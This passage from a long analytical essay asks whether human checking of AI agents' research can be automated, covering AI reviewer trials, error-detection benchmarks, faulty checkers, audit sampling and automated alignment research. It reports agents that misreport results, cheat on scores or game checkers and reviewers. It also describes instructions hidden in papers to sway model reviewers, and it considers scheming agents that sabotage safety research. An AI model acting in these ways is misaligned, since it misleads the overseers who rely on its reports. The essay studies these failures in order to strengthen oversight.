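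The researchers also ran a simpler version of the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second rater who had read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without a critique. Persuasion may explain some of that difference, because a confident critique can make a good answer look bad. The code in these experiments was also much shorter than the code in an agent's research project.

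Later conference trials tested other kinds of help. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which a model commented on the reviews themselves. The team randomly selected half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggested making vague comments more specific, pointed out passages the reviewer seemed to have missed and flagged rude remarks.

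Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adopting an estimated 12,222 suggestions. In the control group, 9% revised theirs. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews without knowing which version was revised, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't apply to everyone who received feedback. The feedback made no significant difference to how many papers the conference accepted. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve existing comments, not add new ones, so the trial can't show whether models help reviewers find errors.

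A newer trial, reported by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compared two rules for reviewers at the ICML 2026 conference. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. Scores and decisions were almost the same under both rules. However, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use, so the two groups behaved more alike than they were supposed to. Even if every reviewer had complied, the trial would have tested models as an aid to reading and writing, not to finding errors.

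Surveys are more favourable. At the AAAI-26 conference, a model with coding and search tools reviewed the submissions. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents to an optional survey preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites trials in which a Google tool gave feedback to authors at two other conferences. Of the participants, 92.1% found it helpful, and 35.4% of those with theory papers found gaps that took over an hour to fix. The second figure is more informative, because an author can confirm a gap in her own proof but may call a review helpful simply because it is polite and detailed.

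### Wasted time, false comfort and persuasion

Model reviewers can produce more comments than anyone has time to check. In Litvak's test, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors but made 512 comments on ten papers. Litvak didn't check the other comments, and many may be right, because the papers had faults of their own. Even so, at five minutes per comment, a person would need more than four hours to check the comments on each paper. With less reasoning, the same model made 704 comments and caught only 66 errors.

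Most comments from AI reviewers may be correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, experts judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. But a correct comment can still be unimportant, and someone has to read it to judge whether it matters.

When a model reports no problems, people may check less carefully. Suppose a person would find 60% of the errors on her own and the model finds 40%. If she stays just as careful after a clean report, and the two miss errors independently, she misses 40% of the 60% that the model missed, so 24% of the errors get past both. If she checks less carefully because of the clean report and finds only 20% of the errors the model missed, 48% get past both, which is more than the 40% she would have missed without the model.

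This is a form of automation bias, and the CriticGPT experiment shows a hint of it. Contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. They may have stopped looking for problems themselves, or they may have had little to add.

Authors can also influence a language-model reviewer with text hidden from human readers. The model receives its instructions and the paper together as text, so it may follow an instruction in the paper to write a favourable review. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, mentions cases of instructions concealed in published figures. To enforce their rules, the organisers of ICML also hid instructions for models, which exposed several hundred reviews by people who had given papers to a model when this was not allowed.

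An agent can influence a reviewer without hiding anything, by revising its work until the score goes up. The ResearchArena agents scored their own work and revised it when the score was too low. Kimi Code's scores for its own experiments rose in 91% of revision rounds, by 2.2 points on average, yet 77% of its finished papers misreported results or settings. The researchers also noticed that the model reviewers credited honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. An agent that revises for such a reviewer could learn to sound modest without doing better experiments.

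### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

Adding another reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. Together they miss only 1% (10% × 10%) if they miss errors independently, but still 10% if they always miss the same ones.

Most pairs of checkers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let m be the share of errors that each checker misses and b the share that neither can recognise. If they miss the other errors independently, the share that gets past both is

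b + (m − b)² / (1 − b).

| Errors that neither can recognise | Errors that each misses, of 1,000 | Errors that both miss, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 5% | 100 | 53 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 |

If both checkers are blind to the same 5% of errors, the second catches only 47 of the 100 errors that the first missed. This matters when an agent checks its own work before sending it to a reviewer based on the same model. The reviewer may catch 90% of errors in a test but fewer than half of those the agent missed. More reviewers with the same blind spot would still miss at least 5% of all errors.

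Litvak roughly measured how much AI reviewers miss the same errors. He tested 11 systems from five companies, and the best system from each company missed 29, 40, 43, 58 and 70 of the 100 errors. If these five had missed errors independently, about two errors would have escaped all five, but seven escaped all 11 systems. Combining systems still helped, raising the number of errors caught from 71 with the best single system to 93 with all 11. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

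Model reviewers also tend to raise the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. This suggests that a panel of three models offers less variety than a panel that includes people. It doesn't prove that models miss the same problems, since two excellent reviewers would also agree often.

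Maier attributes the 936 agents' shared blind spots to their reliance on the same model families. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude. Torres describes a team in a protein-design competition that gave one agent the sole job of reviewing. This helped, but some errors could still get through because the agents shared assumptions. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents, chooses reviewers from different model families where possible to reduce this problem. A short script that counts the saved answers may be a more independent check than another language model because it works completely differently.

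### Who should do what

The organisers of Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written research, used language models to decide which papers people would read. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three models reviewed all 253 complete submissions, and human experts assessed only the 79 with the highest scores, which saved them from reading the other 174. But scores based only on a paper's text are a poor guide to whether its results are right, so this kind of filter could reject sound work that is badly written and let through work that persuades a model, whether or not it is right.

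The evidence better supports having models inspect files and run tests while people judge what the results mean. A model can check every reported number and setting against the files, look for leaks in the code and turn each criticism into a test. Its text-only comments can go back to the agent as suggestions, without counting for or against the result. The person then receives a few tests that changed the conclusion instead of 51 comments, and decides whether each test was fair and what the evidence supports.

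The agent that writes a paper shouldn't control its review. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system in which the research agent runs on GPT-6.1 Sol and a separate agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, manages the process. The managing agent starts the reviewer once the first draft is ready and passes on the review word for word.

The person also needs to check a random sample of the reports that the model passed, because the model's reviews can't reveal the flaws it missed. A small sample can detect only a high rate of missed flaws. If she audits 50 of these reports thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, up to about 6% of all the reports that the model passed could still be flawed.

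## Whether checking will be automated soon after execution

Auditing reports that a model has passed is worth a person's time only while people can find flaws the model missed. Models have improved so quickly on Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test of error detection that this may not last much longer for some kinds of research. If other kinds of checking improve as fast, premise 5, that machines will not soon be able to find errors reliably on their own, will turn out to be false.

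### Is a flaw easier to find than to avoid?

An experiment is sound only if every part of it is, from the data split to the conclusion. If an experiment has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, only 36% of its experiments will be free of errors (0.95²⁰). To reject one of the others, a checker needs to find only one serious fault.

This makes refuting an experiment easier than producing a sound one, but it doesn't make certifying one easier. To certify an experiment, the checker has to rule out a fault at each of the 20 steps, which may be as hard as getting them right. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using agents in economic theory, makes this point about a model that attacks proofs. A claim may still be false even if all the model's attempts to break it have failed.

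Another reason to expect fast progress is that researchers can train models to check. They can plant errors in thousands of papers and reward a model for each error it finds, so they will not run out of training examples.

A reliable checker would also improve the agents it checks, because it could be used to reward sound work during training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. Automated checking and automated execution may therefore arrive together. In areas without a good automatic checker, people will have to keep checking work that agents have had little chance to learn to do well.

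### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used AI to write 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, too many to check by hand, so they needed an automatic checker. Each paper estimates the effect of a policy, such as a tax or a subsidy. They first drew up a list of the errors such a paper can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). A paper might claim that its data came from the US Census Bureau and that the policy raised an outcome by 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, so a checker can be right or wrong about it.

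The CRED benchmark measures how many errors of known types a checker finds in papers. By September 2026 it covered 80 combinations of model and settings. The best models missed more than two-thirds of the errors in early 2025 and one in six by February 2026. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex agent, became the first to find 99% of the errors.

Models also scored low on other early tests. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues, used real errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model had a recall of 21% and a precision of 6%. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used planted errors, and the best score was 39%.

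When most papers are severely flawed, the chance that a paper that passes is free of severe errors depends heavily on the checker's recall. According to an article in The Economist, quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), an automatic checker found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 papers and found none that were error-free. Suppose those 842 are the only severely flawed papers, and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of the other 158, so that 150 papers without severe errors pass.

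| Share of severely flawed papers caught | Severely flawed papers that pass | Other papers that pass | Chance that a passed paper is severely flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 589 | 150 | 80% |
| 83% | 140 | 150 | 48% |
| 99% | 8 | 150 | 5% |

On these assumptions, a pass from a checker as good as the best in February 2026 would have been about as informative as a coin toss, while a pass from one as good as the best in July would have been fairly strong evidence.

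Checking has also become much cheaper. The lowest price for reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for reaching 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

In this field, then, automated checking followed automated execution within months, at least for errors of the types on the list.

### Papers with one error each

The 99% comes from papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper has several, as real papers usually do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have tested some models on papers with two errors, but not yet all of the newest. Cowen's extract also describes a test of 100 papers accepted by the five leading economics journals, in which Refine, a company that makes an AI reviewing tool, raised 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. Only one paper in ten had a grave error, but a checker would still have had to pick it out from dozens of lesser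 problems.

The benchmark also covers only the error types on its list. Its creators don't claim the list is complete and expect it to grow. An error that requires specialist knowledge, such as grouping genes by the first letters of their names, might not fit any category written for economists.

A model that misses 1% of errors would be more useful if its confidence scores showed which of its verdicts were doubtful. So far, the models' scores are too unreliable to use for deciding when a paper no longer needs human review. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also cite a rule of thumb from self-driving cars that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as all the previous ones.

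People still help measure precision, because someone has to judge each reported problem that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), an experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 documents, counted every such report as a false alarm, even if it was correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott instead had a human expert judge the findings of GPT-5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. Their precision figure therefore doesn't apply to the model that reached 99%.

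### Errors that nobody planted

A model that finds planted errors may still miss real ones. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University gave several models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped identify or correct. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model found a real error without substantial human guidance. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally produced a counterexample or a corrected proof. Some models may have seen the corrections during training, which would have made the task easier.

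Four papers is a very small sample, and Toda ran his experiments before GPT-5.6 Sol came out. Theory papers also differ from the data analyses in CRED. But real errors in published papers are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. Unlike planted errors, they got past the author's rereading, the referees and often years of readers, so most of the obvious ones were gone before Toda made his selection.

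Agents' reports have had little checking, and few people read the logs. The reports can therefore still contain errors that careful readers would probably catch, such as a claim of 400 training passes when the logs record 320. Automatic checkers may therefore do better on agents' ordinary mistakes than Toda's results imply.

AI checking tools already find real problems in human work. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that several of the five leading economics journals were trying out one of them, Refine. Ben Golub, one of its creators, said it found problems in at least a third of papers that had already been through referees at top journals. He has an interest in the product, and the figure doesn't show how many problems Refine missed.

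### Research questions without an answer key

CRED can score a checker because each error has a known answer. There is no answer key for whether a research project made a worthwhile contribution, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked that paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, to grade the result.

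One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Each agent could send its finished draft to a separate copy of the model that saw nothing else. This AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it warned the agents of many of the problems that the authors later raised. Both it and the expert objected that the traits in the personas paper were hand-picked. In the other project, the AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six statistics didn't prove that no statistic would work. Nguyen criticised the same inference.

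The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats. Part of the problem was that the reviews mixed the most damaging objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside AI tool was even more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

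The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found 99% of the errors in CRED, and saw nearly all the same failures. A model can therefore be very good at finding listed errors in a finished paper and still fail to identify when criticism of its own project means it should start again.

Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. We learn more from the working records than from the count of failures, because the records show how each project went wrong, and the same mistakes appeared in the trial runs. But the original authors knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core researchers also disclose that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

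The two cases also can't show whether AI reviewers recognise good research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would include some good papers without labelling them.

### Checking the checker

Anyone who relies on an automatic checker needs to know how often it is wrong, and its own verdicts can't tell her. Even simple scoring programs have many faults. For *Veritas* (2026), researchers tested the official checkers of six benchmarks by running answers that they knew to be right or wrong:

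- In Agents' Last Exam, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.
- In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 checkers gave full marks to a solution with one piece missing.
- In MCP-Atlas, where a language model is the judge, 72 of 500 verdicts changed when the judge saw exactly the same input again.

One faulty checker was supposed to measure how precisely an agent had identified genes whose activity differs between conditions. It counted only the genes that did differ, so an agent could name every gene without lowering its score.

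Most of the faults in *Veritas* made the checkers too lenient. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, 24 of the 28 faults in the researchers' checker instead made it reject correct work. The researchers first blamed the model they were testing for all but one of the 28. They found one fault only when three language models produced identical logs that differed from the reference answer.

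*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the direction of the errors depends on what the program checks and who built it. It also explains that when agents train against a checker, random errors in its verdicts mostly slow their learning. But if the agents discover a kind of bad work that the checker reliably accepts, they can learn to produce more of it, and their real performance may stop improving or collapse. A checker that catches 99% of bad work when tested in advance could therefore do much worse in use, because the agents learn to produce the 1% it misses.

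Auditing can also be partly automated. In part of the *Veritas* audit, an AI agent read the checkers' code and wrote answers designed to expose faults, and the researchers confirmed the faults by running those answers. Someone still has to decide what counts as a correct answer, but they can do this for each checker rather than for each report. If a laboratory produces 100,000 reports a year, thoroughly auditing 300 of them would take far fewer people than reading them all. The human skill would still matter, but the number of jobs requiring it might fall sharply.

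### How fast are agents improving?

The pace of improvement is clearest for tasks with checkable answers. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase in a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

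The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

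Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

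None of this measures checking directly. The closest evidence is a task in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

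That is progress, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to grade each attempt by judgement, which is slow, and they may disagree. Progress is therefore hardest to measure in the kinds of checking that are hardest to automate, and it could be faster or slower there than the time horizons imply.

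### Which checks are machines taking over?

Rerunning published code is now largely automatic. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language model to the published code and data behind 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues give an average of $365 per study for leading journals, so reproducing all 4,452 articles by hand would cost about $1.6 million. But a discrepancy may be trivial, and someone has to decide which ones affect a conclusion.

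Some checks don't need a language model. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes a set of fixed rules that found all 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts, with no false alarms on clean ones. A language model with a single prompt found 11, including only one of the five in program code. The comparison favors the rules because the project tested them on the kinds of defect they were built to detect. Rules still make sense wherever someone can state exactly what counts as an error.

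| Checking task | Human share of the work in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning code and comparing the results | Mostly automated | Schwartz and colleagues' 4,452 packages |
| Checking files, numbers and formats against fixed rules | Mostly automated | 27 of 27 planted defects found |
| Finding listed types of error in a paper | Falling fast | Recall in CRED rose from 30% to 99% |
| Finding bugs in code | Falling fast | Models found 31 unreported silent bugs in PyTorch |
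| Designing a test for a new kind of claim | No clear trend | METR's ratings improved, but its staff found no design useful |
| Deciding which flaw sinks a project | No clear trend | Agents in the shadow evaluations treated major and minor flaws alike |
| Judging how far a conclusion reaches | No clear trend | Conflicting results |

The last row could soon move up. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the expert baseline on tests that included interpreting results. But the agents with their own journal often treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. This difference may be partly because TasteVal set the problem in advance, while the journal's agents chose their own.

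A person's job as a checker is therefore likely to change before it disappears. The colleague who doubts the gain from 62.0% to 64.5% no longer needs to rerun the code or count the saved answers herself. She might still have to notice that the baseline's answers look oddly short and decide whether a longer limit makes the comparison fair. Once she has thought of that check, an agent can run it on every later experiment, which leaves her with less to do.

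### Results that would give the human skill a short life

Higher scores on single planted errors would add little, since those scores are already close to the maximum. The following results would be much stronger evidence that people will soon have little to add:

- Experts spend weeks auditing 100 agent-run experiments, with the code and logs, and a model working alone finds nearly every serious flaw they find, without burying it among false alarms.
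- When a model says that a report has a 95% chance of being sound, about 95% of such reports are. People could then limit their audits to the doubtful ones.
- AI reviewers rank a mixture of good and bad papers on unpublished questions much as the experts do, and agents that receive those reviews abandon failing approaches in time to try something better.
- A checker's recall stays high after agents have trained against it for months.

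The most direct test would compare a model working alone with the same model helped by a trained person. If people thoroughly audited 300 randomly chosen reports that the model had passed and found no serious flaw, the true share of seriously flawed reports among all those it passed would probably be below 1%. This result would be meaningful only if the auditors were able to find such flaws, so the organisers should also plant a few to test them.

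In Toda's experiments, the person clearly added something, because the models couldn't locate the errors without him. He could test whether that is still true by giving the same four papers to newer models.

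## What a shortage of checkers means for human oversight

Until a model can do all the checking, a laboratory has more reports than its skilled checkers can read. How it divides their time among those reports determines how much it can know about its own research.

### A hundred audits a week

Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 1,000 reports a week, and 20 people can each spend 20 hours a week auditing them. If each audit takes four hours, they can audit 100 reports, or 10%. Suppose also that 5% of the reports contain a serious defect and that an audit finds such a defect 60% of the time. The 60% rate is generous, since the human-only teams in the AI Replication Games missed nearly 80% of the known errors.

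If the checkers pick reports at random, each audit has a 3% chance of exposing a defect (0.05 × 0.60). They find three in an average week. The chance that all 100 audits find nothing is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or about 5%.

Over two weeks, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

A hundred random audits are therefore enough to notice a general problem. If a faulty update to the agents raised the share of defective reports to 20%, the checkers would find about 12 defects a week instead of three, and somebody would investigate. The audits are less useful for measuring the defect rate precisely. Finding three defects in one week is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. After 13 weeks and 39 defects found, the range narrows to between 3.5% and 6.5%.

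The same audits say almost nothing about any single report. Of the week's 50 defective reports, 47 go undetected, mostly because nobody opened them. A report that nobody audited still has a 5% chance of a serious defect. If checkers never reject sound work, a report that passed an audit has a chance of

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

These risks grow when a decision depends on several results. If a manager relies on ten unaudited reports and defects occur independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one report is seriously wrong. If all ten have passed an audit, the chance is still 19%.

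### Which hundred reports?

The laboratory can choose which reports to check instead of picking them at random. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reports will influence a major decision, and defects are as common among them as among the rest, so 2.5 of the 50 are defective on average. Suppose also that an automatic checker flags 100 reports, including 40 of the week's 50 defective ones.

| How the laboratory spends 100 audits | Defects found, of 50 | Defects left in the 50 reports behind decisions | Does it show how common defects are? |
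|---|---|---|---|
| On random reports | 3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| On the 50 reports behind decisions, two audits each | 2.1 | 0.4 | Only among those 50 |
| On the 100 reports with an alarm | 24 | 1.3 | No |

Auditing flagged reports exposes eight times as many defects as auditing at random. But ten defective reports were not flagged, and people who open only flagged reports will never learn whether the number missed is ten or 200.

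Auditing by importance, as drug regulators do, protects the decisions best, but it works only if someone knows in advance which results matter. A small report confirming that a scoring program works may look unimportant even though fifty later experiments depend on it. A second audit also helps less than the table implies if both checkers tend to miss the same things.

A mix of targeted and random audits is probably best. The laboratory could audit each of the 50 important reports once, then use 30 audits on reports flagged by the automatic checker and 20 on random reports. Ignoring overlaps, this would find about nine defects a week and miss one in the reports used for decisions. The 20 random audits would find nothing in more than half of weeks, but over 13 weeks they would almost certainly reveal a 5% defect rate. They would also show what the automatic checker misses.

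### Results that decide what happens to a model

AI companies use research results to decide whether to train, release or trust a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists high-stakes decisions in which AI might play a part, including launching or scaling up training runs, dividing computing power among teams and deploying models.

A bug that makes a model look worse in a test of ability can make it look better in a test of safety. Suppose a laboratory tests a model in 1,000 situations designed to elicit deception, and it would deceive the user in 100 of them. If 200 calls to the model fail at random and the scoring program counts an empty answer as harmless, the measured rate falls from 10% to about 8%. People are less inclined to question this good news than the lower score that the same failures would cause in a test of accuracy.

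### Agents and 28 safety researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could do some of this research. They chose ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying instructions an outsider has hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and use it to train a small public model for about half an hour, and a separate program would then score the result.

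On each safety test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The program combines three to five tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. A method that scores 80% on two tests and zero on a third therefore scores zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This discourages agents from focusing on the easiest test.

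Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same tests. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

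The comparison favours the agents. They saw each score and tried again, whereas the people submitted an idea and couldn't improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. And on three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities, so an agent needed only a slight success to win. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a case for dividing the work, not as a direct contest. In their view, people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

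### When the test is the thing to check

That division makes the tests critical. Chen and colleagues took many precautions against misleading scores. Agents never saw the test questions and had to describe each method before they knew its result. Another model compared that description with the code. For each failure, the researchers kept one test hidden, and the top-scoring method improved on the hidden test in all ten cases. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had only resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

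These precautions don't help if a test measures the wrong thing. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, a commentary on the experiment, describes agents that optimised for a single test of obedience to hidden instructions. Their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two other tests of the same failure. The negative score means the model did worse than before training. A report of the 70.9% could have been accurate, and a checker who traced the number to its log would have approved it. To find the problem, she would have had to ask whether one test was enough.

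The rule meant to protect the model's other abilities had a similar weakness. It rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on some ability lay entirely below the original model's. According to the commentary, some methods passed even though the model lost 9.5 to 12 points on an instruction-following test. The rule in effect treats a non-significant loss as no loss, and a smaller test would make it easier to pass because the intervals would be wider.

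In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the others. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. In the main experiment, Petri was the only test not used to choose a method. This time the agent optimised for it, so a good score was weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

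Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests only approximate how a model will behave in use, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They have also narrowed the wording of their main claim. The work was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

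The 1,601 methods depended on only a few dozen tests, which makes a shortage of checkers somewhat easier to manage. The 20 checkers in the earlier example would need 16 weeks to audit 1,601 reports at four hours each, but five weeks to audit 50 tests at 40 hours each. Because one bad test can distort the results of hundreds of experiments, the checkers' time is probably better spent on the tests.

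### Can people judge safety research at all?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argued in April 2025 that the answer depends on how people can evaluate the work. He distinguishes three kinds of research:

- In "number-go-up" research, a clear metric settles whether a method worked.
- In "normal science", people have to interpret the results, but further experiments or mathematical checks can correct them.
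- In conceptual research, neither is available when people need an answer, so they can only think and argue. Much of philosophy is like this, and so is part of any overall argument that a new model is safe.

People have judged normal science well and conceptual questions much less well. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He plans to automate that part first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and measure whether those people can spot them with an AI assistant's help.

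People can also judge how the work came about. If an agent trained on easy physics problems does well on medium ones, that is some evidence that it will do well on hard ones whose answers nobody can check.

Carlsmith sees two reasons why safety research may still be harder to automate than other science. First, mistakes can do more harm. A company can repeat a training run spoiled by an error, but an error in the argument that a model is safe might lead to irreversible harm. Second, the AI might be scheming, meaning that it deliberately undermines the research to gain power. A manager whose code reviews catch honest bugs may miss one an employee hid on purpose. Trials with ordinary planted errors therefore can't show how well people would do against a scheming agent.

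Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute replied in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even without scheming. They point out that science usually corrects its errors through later work, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous model before that happens. They also expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human ones, because training that rewards agents for work people approve of removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

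Another concern is how people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose each of ten experiments has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly clear it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is about 5%. Auditing each report separately would not reveal this, because the error is in treating the results as independent.

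The work with the 28 researchers supports Carlsmith's optimism about failures that people can already measure. The method that worked on only one test supports Bowkis and colleagues, because choosing what to measure required judgement even in a task with a clear score. Carlsmith accepts that an argument for a model's safety is partly conceptual. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether better experiments can make such judgements reliable before companies have to depend on them.

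### Has less review done any harm?

Companies that write software with AI have already cut back on human review, apparently without a rise in visible failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output. Code changes per developer did double, and AI came to write about 90% of all changes. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

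The firm achieved this by letting more work bypass human reviewers and automating part of the reviewing, not by reviewing faster. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled. If human review had been catching many serious problems, we might expect these changes to have caused more reverts. This is evidence against alarm, at least for ordinary software.

It has limits even there. By April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold and all changes 1.8-fold, so the share of changes that were reverted fell even though the number of reverts rose. Developers may also have given AI the safer jobs. He and his colleagues add that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain.

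Counting reverts is likely to miss even more errors in research than in software. Developers revert a change when somebody notices that it broke something. A scoring program that counts failed calls as harmless causes no visible failure, and no customer complains about a misattributed number, so the next experiment builds on the wrong result. If nobody reads the reports, a laboratory could have many false findings without reverting anything.

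AI developers' own code shows a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable use of AI, and the typical rate for AI-assisted changes was about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had also fallen, to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

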